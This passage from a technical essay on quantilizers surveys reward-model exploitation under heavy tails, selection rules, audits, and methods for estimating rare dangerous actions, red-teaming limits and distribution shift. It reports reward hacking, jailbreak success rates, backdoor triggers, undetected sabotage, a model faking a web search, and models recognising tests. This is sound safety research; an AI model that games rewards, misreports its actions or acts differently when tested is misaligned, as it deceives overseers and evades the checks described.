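Here Q(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a. The divergence approaches the KL divergence as α falls towards 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows without limit. Raising the ratio to a power penalises rare, extreme departures from the base distribution heavily. For the three agents that exploit errors above 10^4, 10^6 and 10^8, the order-2 divergence is 4.6, 9.2 and 13.8 nats, so it rises as their KL divergence falls.

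*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Rényi limit of any order above 1 keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In this class, the chance of exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants, so smaller values of θ allow heavier tails. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee: its average score grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). If θ is 0.5, going from n = 100 to n = 10,000 doubles ln n and so roughly quadruples this bound. The x^-2 tail is heavier than any in this class. With that tail, even an order-2 limit lets the average score grow without bound, though very slowly, while a density-ratio limit still keeps it bounded.

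The same paper derives the best policy under a Rényi limit. This policy gives no probability to actions that score below some threshold t, and multiplies the base probability of the others by a factor proportional to (score − t)^(1/(α − 1)). With α = 2, the factor grows in proportion to score − t. As α tends to infinity, the exponent falls to zero and the policy becomes the quantilizer, which gives every action above the threshold the same factor. Under a KL limit, the factor grows exponentially with the score, so a few enormous scores can dominate.

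Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the ratings of a small reward model. A stronger reward model, which they never used in training, stood in for true value. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. They trained for up to 1,500 steps with a penalty on either the KL divergence or a Rényi divergence of order 2 to 10, and evaluated the model on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps. Under the KL penalty with amplified scores, the training score generally kept rising, while the stronger model's rating rose and then collapsed. Under the Rényi penalties, the stronger model's rating typically rose and then levelled off.

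In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from flaws in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 5,000 prompts to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by producing token sequences that can be meaningless as text but still score highly. They again used a second reward model as a check. Under a KL penalty, the target model's score kept rising while the second model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and then stabilized, and order 4 suppressed extreme scores more.

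Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty in the comparison the same weight, but a Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same policy. The Rényi agents therefore faced a stronger penalty, and some of their stability may come from its strength rather than its shape.

The first experiment is also less relevant to quantilizers than it seems, because raising scores to a power doesn't change their order. A quantilizer would have made the same choices whether the power was 1 or 10. The attack on the reward model is closer to a real threat, but a quantilizer would encounter such sequences only if its base already produced them at a rate that isn't tiny compared with q. All these limits are relative to the base, as the cost bound is.

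### Choosing differently among the same draws

Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The same limit holds for any rule that returns one of n draws from the base, so designers can change how an agent chooses among its draws without loosening the cost bound. Two methods from 2026 do this to reduce the damage from bad scores.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adapts the selection rule to each prompt. The method draws n responses, measures how the top scores are spread, and picks one response at random with weights that increase with the score. If high scores are rare, the weights increase almost exponentially, as they would under a KL penalty. If many responses score near the top, the weights increase almost in proportion to the score, which is more cautious.

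They use "heavy-tailed" differently from Kwa and colleagues, to describe the crowded case, where much of the base's probability lies near the maximum score. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, so no score can be enormous. In their model, the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 2, 10% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 0.2 only one in ten billion does.

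The tests of Best-of-Tails used two mathematics benchmarks and a set of multiple-choice questions, with three language models and four reward models. As n rose from 1 to 1,024, the accuracy of best-of-n typically rose and then fell. The accuracy of a rule with purely proportional weights stopped improving early but didn't fall. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the proportional rule and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. Its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters.

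This method estimates the tail from the base's responses, so the weights for the same scorer can differ under another base. Hsu and colleagues' error bound also depends on the base through a coverage term, which grows when the base rarely produces the best responses.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, change the score instead. They train a small network on the base model's ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal activity. The network predicts well for responses similar to its training data and badly for unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score. A response then needs to have a high original score and resemble what the base model normally writes.

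They trained this penalty on one set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, and tested it on that set and two harder ones. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model with 512 draws:

| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

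On BigBench-Hard, choosing by score alone reached 17.3% accuracy with fewer draws but fell to 1.7% with more, so almost all the highest-scoring answers were wrong. On both harder tests, ignoring the score and picking the most typical response worked best. On one school mathematics problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

The penalty depends on the base more than any other method here does, because the base defines what counts as typical. It can't detect the base's own bad habits and may even favour them. It should lower the score of text by a dangerous author who rarely appears in a language model's output, unless that author writes like everyone else. Yu and colleagues expect their results to apply to safety, but they tested only reasoning problems. Their proof that the penalty beats ordinary best-of-n covers only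 a simplified linear model.

Networks that matched the reward model's activity more closely gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted its activity on strange responses well, which made those responses harder to detect.

### Auditing the top of the ranking

A more direct approach is to check whether the highest-scoring actions are any good. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses samples with known true values to find the n at which true value peaks. Gui and colleagues' audit, from October 2026, also needs such samples, and its central measure is the quantity a quantilizer's designer wants to know.

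They rank the base's responses to each prompt by score and find the average true value at each rank. Their measure, the *tail excess*, is the average true value of the top-ranked responses minus the average over all responses. For a q-quantilizer, the tail excess of the top fraction q is its gain over the base. If it is negative, the agent would do better to ignore the score.

Gui and colleagues applied this to 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt from four language models. In the top eighth of the ranking, they found a negative tail excess in 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them in code generation. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 would have done worse than its base in those six cases, writing working programs less often, and at least as well in the other 59. Strict selection sometimes caused large losses. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling model as the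 scorer, best-of-32 produced correct programs 16.5 percentage points less often than a single draw. Kwa and colleagues had found light tails in a Starling model of the same size.

The audit can also set a limit on n. Gui and colleagues looked for a negative tail excess in half of the data and, where they found one, used that half to choose the best n. They then measured the effect on the other half. Compared with always using 32 draws, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points on average over all 65. A softer selection rule did about as well.

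Tail excess was barely better at predicting where a cap would help than a much simpler measure, the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, tail excess scored 0.983 and ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference that could be chance. The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without true values, scored 0.355. This is a reason for caution about methods that use scores alone, although Gui and colleagues lacked the data for a controlled comparison with Best-of-Tails.

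An audit of this kind cannot validate stricter selection than it tested. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of responses, there is a score that performs almost identically to the tested one up to that number of draws but returns to the base's average with more draws. A flaw confined to the top 1 in 100,000 of the ranking affects at most 0.1% of a 0.01-quantilizer's choices, but it can affect all the choices of a quantilizer with q = 10^-5. A designer who has labelled 32 responses to each prompt therefore has no evidence for setting q far below 1/32.

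The results also hold only for the base that produced the responses. Gui and colleagues found that the risk depends on the pairing of language model and reward model, so a designer who switches to a safer base has to label new responses, even if the scorer and the tasks stay the same.

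## Estimating the probability of dangerous actions

To apply the cost bound, designers need to know the danger probability p, even when it is tiny. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw many actions from γ, label each as dangerous or harmless, and count the dangerous ones. Labelling 32 responses to each prompt can show whether a score picks good answers, but the sample will almost never include an action that the base produces once in a million draws.

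### The limit from a clean sample

If the base distribution is good, most samples drawn to test it will contain no dangerous actions. If each draw is dangerous with probability p, the chance that n independent draws contain no dangerous action is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). That chance falls to about 5% when np reaches 3. If p were above 3/n, at least 95% of samples would contain a dangerous action, so after a sample with none, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n.

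| Limit on p | Labelled draws, none dangerous | Time for one person at one label a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 25 years |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 2,500 years |
| 10^-10 | 30 billion | 250,000 years |

With q = 0.01, the first row covers a single decision, and a million decisions need the last.

A base also has a good chance of passing only if p is far below the limit. If p is exactly 10^-6, there is only a 5% chance that three million draws will contain no dangerous actions. For the base to pass 95% of the time, p has to be below about 1.7 × 10^-8, nearly 60 times lower. One dangerous action in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

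Measuring p takes even more draws than putting an upper bound on it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that plain sampling needs about 10^11 draws to estimate a probability of 10^-9 with a relative standard error of 10%.

The draws must also cover enough situations. Suppose the designers take 3,000 draws from each of 1,000 prompts and find no dangerous actions. Those three million draws cover only 1,000 situations. If the base always does something dangerous on one prompt in 1,000, a test of this size has a 37% chance of including no such prompt. When a danger is confined to a few prompts, the upper limit on its probability stays at about 3/1,000, however many times the designers sample each prompt.

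Sampling too few responses per prompt can be just as misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models trained to refuse them. For each request, they first took each model's single most likely response, then sampled 10,000 responses. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

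| Model | Most likely response only | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A 0.001-quantilizer whose score rewarded compliance would behave very differently with Llama-3.1-8B as its base distribution than with Phi-4, even though the two models look almost equally safe when judged by one response per request.

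### Detectors that miss things

Nobody will label three million plans by hand, so a program, often another language model, has to do most of the work. Suppose it catches a fraction s of dangerous actions. The chance of no alarm in n draws is then about e^(−nps), and the limit becomes:

p ≤ 3/(ns)

A detector that catches half of all dangerous actions only doubles the number of draws needed. One that catches 1% multiplies it by 100.

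Designers can't easily measure s for the dangers that matter. If a detector catches all of 100 known examples, they can be 95% confident that s is at least 0.97 for examples of that kind. But the base's real dangers may be of another kind, such as subtle sabotage in working code. If the detector catches only 1% of those, three million draws with no detections only limit p to 10^-4, instead of 10^-6. Angell and colleagues, who used language models as judges, acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that such judges miss. A quantilizer may also favour the missed actions, because a score and a detector built from similar models are likely to make similar mistakes.

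A detector that also flags one harmless plan in 1,000 raises 3,000 false alarms in three million draws. People then have to check every alarm, because otherwise the false ones would hide any p far below 10^-3. If the checkers recognize only 90% of the real dangers among the alarms, s falls by another tenth.

### Why mean cost is harder to measure

The 3/n limit treats all dangerous actions alike, whereas the cost bound depends on the base's average harm. Suppose one action does 10^9 units of harm and has a probability of 10^-8, so it adds 10 to the average. A test of a million draws will miss it 99% of the time, leaving those 10 units out of the measured average. In the remaining 1% of tests, the action usually appears once and adds 1,000 to the measured average, a hundred times too much. The test is right on average over many repetitions, but every single result is badly wrong. In a typical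 sample all the observed costs are small, so their spread doesn't reveal the error.

Designers can put an upper limit on average harm only if they know C, the greatest harm that any action could do. After n draws without a catastrophe, they can be 95% confident that catastrophes add at most 3C/n to the average. If C is 10^9, a million such draws give a limit of 3,000 units, and lowering the limit to 10 takes 300 million. If C has no known upper limit, no number of draws can limit the average. Reducing C by a factor of 1,000, for example by restricting the agent's access, therefore lowers the limit as much as making 1,000 times as many draws without a catastrophe.

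The same problem affects Carey's k, the average loss that the score leaves out. If a designer estimates k from demonstrations that contain no catastrophe, the estimate includes only ordinary losses.

### Testing the base or testing the quantilizer

Designers could skip the base and test the finished agent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses about 100 base draws for each action, so n base draws yield nq actions. If none of these is dangerous, the limit on the agent's danger is 3/(nq). Testing the base with the same n draws limits p to 3/n, and selection multiplies that by at most 1/q, which gives 3/(nq) again. The two tests differ in how much labelling they take and in how widely the result applies:

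| | Test the base | Test the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Base draws | 3 million | 3 million |
| Actions to label | 3 million | 30,000 |
| Limit on the agent's danger | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| Scores covered | All | The one tested |

Testing the base distribution takes 1/q times as many labels as testing the quantilizer, but the result still holds if the designers later change the score. A test of the quantilizer covers only the plans that one score puts in the top 1%, and a new score may select plans that nobody has labelled.

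Retesting after every change takes little work, but the more scores the designers test, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Suppose they try 20 scores, each with a true probability of 10^-4 that an action is dangerous, and keep the first one that passes with 30,000 clean actions. Each score has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A clean test of the base avoids this problem because one result applies to all 20 scores.

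Neither test accounts for whether the score favors dangerous actions. If danger is unrelated to score, an agent built on a base with p = 10^-6 takes a dangerous action with probability 10^-6, a hundredth of the limit in the table. To show this by testing the agent, designers would have to label three million of its actions, which would require 300 million base draws.

### Importance sampling

To get below the sampling limit, designers can draw from a different distribution in which dangerous actions are common and then correct for the difference. This is called importance sampling. Suppose the base's danger probability is 10^-6, and a *proposal distribution*, r, makes every dangerous action 100,000 times as likely, so that a tenth of its draws are dangerous. Each dangerous draw counts with a weight of γ(a)/r(a), which here is 10^-5, and harmless draws count as zero:

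estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ γ(a)/r(a), summed over the dangerous draws

A thousand draws contain about 100 dangerous actions, so the estimate is 100 × 10^-5/1,000, or 10^-6, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million draws for the same accuracy.

The weighted draws can also be used to estimate how selection changes the probability of a dangerous action. If 30% of the dangerous weight lies above the cut-off for the top 1% of the base, then f is about 0.3, and the agent takes a dangerous action with probability of about 0.3 × p/q. Repeating this for another score requires rescoring the same actions but not relabelling them.

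Importance sampling requires the designers to calculate γ(a) for any action. They can do this for a language model by multiplying its token probabilities, but not for a human demonstrator.

Finding a good proposal is the hard part. Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of their five models by adding a vector that pushes the model away from refusing to its internal activations. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they also mixed in the original model's probabilities or switched back to the original model partway through a response. Their estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many draws, and 500 draws were enough for probabilities of around 10^-4. They could not reliably check estimates of smaller probabilities, because 10,000 plain samples rarely contain an event much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

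Yang and colleagues estimated even smaller probabilities with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original. They tested it on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because another method can calculate its true probability precisely. For a typical GPT-2 event with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-7, 95% of estimates from 128 draws were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Training each copy took another 38,400 draws. Even counting those, the method needed on average more than 800 times fewer draws than plain sampling for events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7.

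A word is an easy target because its probability can guide the training directly. When the event required three given words in any order, the best saving was a factor of 11. To estimate the probability that an agent quietly sabotages its task, designers would need a substitute that can guide the training, such as the probability of a command that sabotage requires. Yang and colleagues warn that a substitute that is too broad only wastes draws, but one that omits some forms of the danger can ruin the estimate.

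For example, suppose the base can do harm in two ways, one with probability 10^-7 and the other with probability 9 × 10^-7. The proposal makes the first way common and leaves the second as rare as before. A thousand draws then nearly always give an estimate of 10^-7, a tenth of the true figure. About once in 1,100 tests, the second kind of action appears and the estimate jumps to 10^-3. The method is still statistically unbiased, since the rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. But a designer who runs it once will almost certainly conclude that the base is ten times safer than it is. The usual diagnostics don't reveal the problem, because the observed weights look steady.

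### Estimates from a model's internal activations

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a dangerous action only if it finds examples of that action, which is sometimes infeasible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be impossible to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is hopeless, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton looked for a method that similarly estimates probabilities from the model's structure instead of from examples.

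The method, called quadratic logit decomposition, has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its internal activity just before it chooses an output token.
2. Split each record into two parts: its component along one direction that matters for the target token, and everything else.
3. Treat the two parts as independent and combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records.
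4. Count the share of these that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 inputs there are 4.3 billion combinations, so the method can register events far too rare to appear among the inputs themselves.

Wu and Hilton tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random input they chose up to 256 tokens that the model would output with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and they found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. The model always chose its most likely token, so all the randomness lay in the inputs. They compared the new method with two kinds of importance sampling and two simple baselines, allowing each about 65,536 runs of the model. Converted from their squared errors, the typical factors by which the estimates missed were:

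| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target token's margin | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, one token at a time | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling over whole inputs | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did better at every model size. Recombining activations beat a constant guess, but by less in the larger models. Adding far more samples didn't close the gap, because the two parts being recombined aren't independent. These factors also make all the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates using known probabilities for other tokens, which a designer facing an unknown danger wouldn't have.

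Predicting one token is also very different from predicting a harmful plan. The approach is appealing because it might still work when a danger is too well hidden for any search to find. So far, even on four-layer models, it doesn't work well enough to support a safety claim.

### Multilevel splitting

Another approach breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Choose levels that lead towards the danger, each harder to reach than the last, so that:

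P(danger) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(danger, given the last level)

If each of six steps succeeds one time in ten, the probability that all six succeed is 10^-6. At each level, the procedure keeps the samples that got furthest, makes varied copies of them and measures how many reach the next level. With 1,000 samples per level, the first level requires 1,000 runs, and each later level keeps 100 samples and adds 900 new ones. Six levels therefore require 5,500 runs instead of millions.

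Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often random prompts make a model generate 20,000 tokens. The method needs only prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models. They estimated the probability at 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, using 3,700 prompts, and at 1.3% for GPT-5.4, using 1,900 prompts. They checked the method against plain sampling in four cases with open-weight models, and most runs agreed. They make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities.

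Eshra and colleagues built each random prompt from 40 tokens in the vocabulary of a small language model. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so they present the figures as comparisons under fixed conditions, not as rates in ordinary use.

A quantilizer's designer will more often want the probability for one prompt, where the randomness lies in what the base writes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split partly written responses instead of prompts. Suppose the model has begun 1,000 plans, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them, with a total weight of 0.01, look suspicious. The procedure replaces those ten with 500 copies weighted 0.00002 each, and the other 990 with 500 copies weighted 0.00198 each. The original model then continues all 1,000 copies, and the procedure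 repeats at several points. The estimate of p is the total weight of the dangerous plans at the end.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average whatever signal decides which plans look suspicious, though a poor signal makes individual estimates less accurate. All the text comes from the original model, so designers who change their definition of dangerous can reuse the same plans with the same weights. With importance sampling, a proposal trained for the old definition may hardly ever produce the plans that only the new one counts as dangerous.

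Splitting can also run on a model's internal activity. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested this with the models and tokens from Wu and Hilton's experiments but, unlike Wu and Hilton, did not adjust the estimates to known answers. Importance sampling often found no example of the rarest outputs and returned zero. Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was the closest on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Recombining activations scored best on a measure that penalized underestimates heavily.

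A designer deciding whether to trust a base should probably use a measure of that kind. Rejecting a safe base wastes effort, but accepting a dangerous one because the estimated probability of dangerous actions fell to zero could be disastrous. Unlike 3/n, an estimate of zero also doesn't put an upper limit on that probability.

Splitting works well when an event has visible intermediate stages. For example, a response must pass 5,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. Some events lack such stages. Half of a backdoor's trigger phrase may have no effect, and if the only harmful step in a plan is in its last line, splitting has no basis for favouring one partial plan over another before that line.

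### Forecasts from extreme values

With any of these methods, a designer still has to deal with variation between situations. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of their harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A designer who measured p only on the original wording would have missed almost all of the risk.

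Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst case among many prompts by testing far fewer. They first measure, for each test prompt, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, if P(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln P(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate to larger n.

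For example, suppose the behaviour has a probability of 10^-6 on the one-in-100 prompt and 10^-4 on the one-in-1,000 prompt. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again at each further step:

| One prompt in | Probability of the behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^-4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
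| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If these were the probabilities of dangerous actions under a base distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer could act dangerously up to 1% of the time on the one-in-1,000 prompt and every time on the one-in-100,000 prompt.

The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the rest must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72%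 of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value forecasts.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability of a harmful answer in any wording. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer to each of 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict how likely the riskiest of the remaining requests was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions matched the results well.

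This kind of forecast assumes that the worst prompts follow the same trend as less bad ones. It also rests on only ten data points, and Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude, using new prompts from the same source as the original ones. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a backdoor trigger, the other prompts show no sign of it, so the forecast will be far too low. The method is more useful for dangers that increase steadily as requests become more pointed.

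### What adversarial search can establish

Before releasing a model, developers usually red-team it, meaning they have people or programs try to make it misbehave. A successful attempt proves that a dangerous action exists. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that automated attacks show whether someone can break a model's safeguards, but not how likely that is with realistic users.

Jones and colleagues give two weaknesses of search. It does not account for how often the base distribution would produce what it finds, and it can miss common failures by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck. The first weakness matters because a dangerous plan as improbable as the highest-scoring sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would be irrelevant to any quantilizer.

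When the base is a language model, however, designers can calculate the probability of any plan the search finds. If a dangerous plan a has probability γ(a) in an ordinary situation, then p in that situation is at least γ(a). If the search finds several distinct dangerous plans, p is at least the sum of their probabilities. If it finds just one with a probability of 10^-7, designers know, without drawing millions of samples, that the base fails the standard of 10^-10 for a million decisions by a factor of 1,000. The true p may be far higher, since the same plan can be worded in many ways and the search found only one of them.

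A search that finds no dangerous actions doesn't give an upper limit on their probability. Ten thousand failed attempts to find one are not random draws from γ, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply. The failure may mean that the base distribution is safe, or that the searchers lacked the right idea. More effort makes the second explanation less likely, but nobody has a formula for how much less.

A search for failures can help estimate their probability if we know how likely the search was to try each input. Wu and Hilton adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a program for finding prompts that break a model's safeguards, to sample inputs with known relative probabilities. The adapted version was the better of their two importance samplers on the four-layer models. Its probability estimates still depended on the search reaching every important kind of failure.

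## Whether test results hold in deployment

Any estimate of the danger probability p is an average over the situations in the test. Write T(x) for how often situation x comes up in testing, and p(x) for the probability that a draw from the base distribution is dangerous in that situation:

p = Σ T(x) × p(x)

Very different bases can have the same average. Suppose the bases of two coding agents both have p = 10^-6. Base A does something dangerous once in a million draws, whatever the situation. Base B is safe except when a server's disk is full and holds the only backup, and then it always deletes the backup. That situation makes up one test in a million. But the main customer runs old servers with small disks, so in deployment the situation comes up once in 1,000 decisions.

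| Chance of a dangerous action | Base A | Base B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, in tests | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| 0.01-quantilizer, in tests (worst case) | 10^-4 | 10^-6 |
| Base, in deployment | 10^-6 | 10^-3 |
| 0.01-quantilizer, in deployment (worst case) | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |

Someone who tested the finished quantilizers might well prefer base B, because selection can't make an action more likely when it is already certain. But in deployment, a million decisions with base B would include about 1,000 deleted backups.

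### Reweighting for a known shift

If designers know how often each situation will come up in deployment, D(x), they can correct for the difference. Each test result gets a weight w(x) = D(x)/T(x), and the weighted average is the danger probability in deployment:

p in deployment = Σ T(x) × w(x) × p(x)

Suppose one test in 1,000 is an emergency, but one deployment decision in ten will be. Each emergency test then has a weight of 100. If a million tests contain ten dangerous actions, all in emergencies, p is 10^-5 in the tests and 10^-3 in deployment.

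No weighted average can exceed the largest weight, w_max, times the unweighted one. This is the argument behind the cost bound, applied to situations instead of actions, and the two factors multiply:

chance that the quantilizer acts dangerously in deployment ≤ (w_max/q) × p in tests

With w_max = 1,000 and q = 0.01, a base with p = 10^-6 in tests could give a 10% chance of danger per decision. To meet the standard of 10^-10 in deployment, a base would need p = 10^-13 in tests.

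The largest weight also determines how tightly clean tests limit p in deployment. A million clean tests limit p to 3 × 10^-6 on the test distribution, but only 1,000 of them were emergencies, so the limit for emergencies alone is 3/1,000. Because emergencies make up a tenth of deployment cases, they add 3 × 10^-4 to the limit there. Designers who expect this shift should stage far more emergencies.

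Reweighting fails for situations that the tests leave out. If 1% of deployment decisions arise in situations that never occur in the tests, those situations have T(x) = 0 and drop out of the sum. The true danger probability could then be a percentage point higher than the estimate, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. Carey's result about actions that the base never takes comes from the same gap in the evidence.

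Designers also have to know the weights. They can count the situations in their tests, but they have to guess how people will use the agent next year. They can count only the categories they thought to record. If "emergency" covers both small fires and earthquakes, the mix within that category can shift without changing any weight.

### What a formal guarantee assumes

*Conformal* methods use a labelled sample to guarantee a limit on errors, without assuming a particular model of the data. For example, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding whom to treat when treatment helps some people and harms others. The user chooses a limit α on the probability that the next person both receives the treatment and does worse than they would have without it.

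The procedure scores each person for how risky treatment looks. For a new person, it counts the labelled people who may have been harmed even though they looked at least as safe as the new person. It adds one to this count, divides by one more than the number of labelled people, and treats the new person only if the result is at most α. The limit holds for any sample size, even if the scores are poor. Poor scores only reduce the number of people treated. In a study of AI conversations meant to weaken conspiracy beliefs, the procedure treated over 90% of the test participants while keeping the harm rate to about 2.5%.

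The "distribution-free" guarantee still depends on several assumptions. The new person has to come from the same population as the labelled ones, which rules out a shift between testing and deployment. If there is a shift, Jin and Egami multiply the weights by the density ratio between the two populations, but the guarantee stays exact only if that ratio is known. Treatment in the labelled data must have been random or have depended only on recorded characteristics, and in the second case the guarantee becomes approximate. Somebody also has to observe the outcome, a condition that hidden sabotage would violate. Finally, one person's treatment mustn't affect another's outcome, and an agent whose actions change the situations it meets later would strain this condition.

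Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average across people, so a 2.5% harm rate could mean that treatment always harms one small group. Jin and Egami's method can protect a group chosen in advance if it uses only labelled data from that group, but this brings back the problem of having few examples.

The sample size also limits how strict α can be. With n labelled cases, the number compared with α can never be below 1/(n + 1). To act at all with α = 10^-10, a system would need about ten billion labelled cases, so conformal methods are also subject to the sampling limit on clean tests.

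*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method more similar to quantilization. It starts with a safe policy and a more ambitious, untested one, and caps the agent's probability of taking any action at a multiple of the safe policy's probability. A quantilizer's designer sets this multiple by choosing q. Prinster and colleagues instead calculate it from the safe policy's record, raising it step by step until the estimated harm reaches the user's limit.

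The estimate includes an allowance for the maximum harm the next action could do, in proportion to the largest weight. With 1,000 clean draws and harm measured from 0 to 1, the allowance is about 1% if weights go up to 10 and 9% if they go up to 100. With a million clean draws, it falls to 0.01% for weights up to 100. The method can't be used if harm has no known maximum.

The theorem also assumes that the safe policy's average harm is already within the limit, so the method needs a trustworthy base to start with. It assumes, among other things, that situations stay stable over time. Prinster and colleagues tested tolerances suited to mild failures. In one set of experiments, they let the agent break a constraint up to 20% of the time. In another, a small language model designed sequences resembling biological molecules, and tolerances above 60% gave the best results.

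### How close forecasts have come

OpenAI has checked some of its forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the new model's rate after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

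The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real software, not to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

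That is encouraging for common failures. But a 21-fold error in p makes a quantilizer's limit p/q wrong by the same factor, and these misbehaviours are much more common than the dangers a designer has to rule out.

### Bases that recognise tests

So far, we have treated p(x) as a fixed property of the base in each situation. But a capable model may also respond to signs that the situation isn't real.

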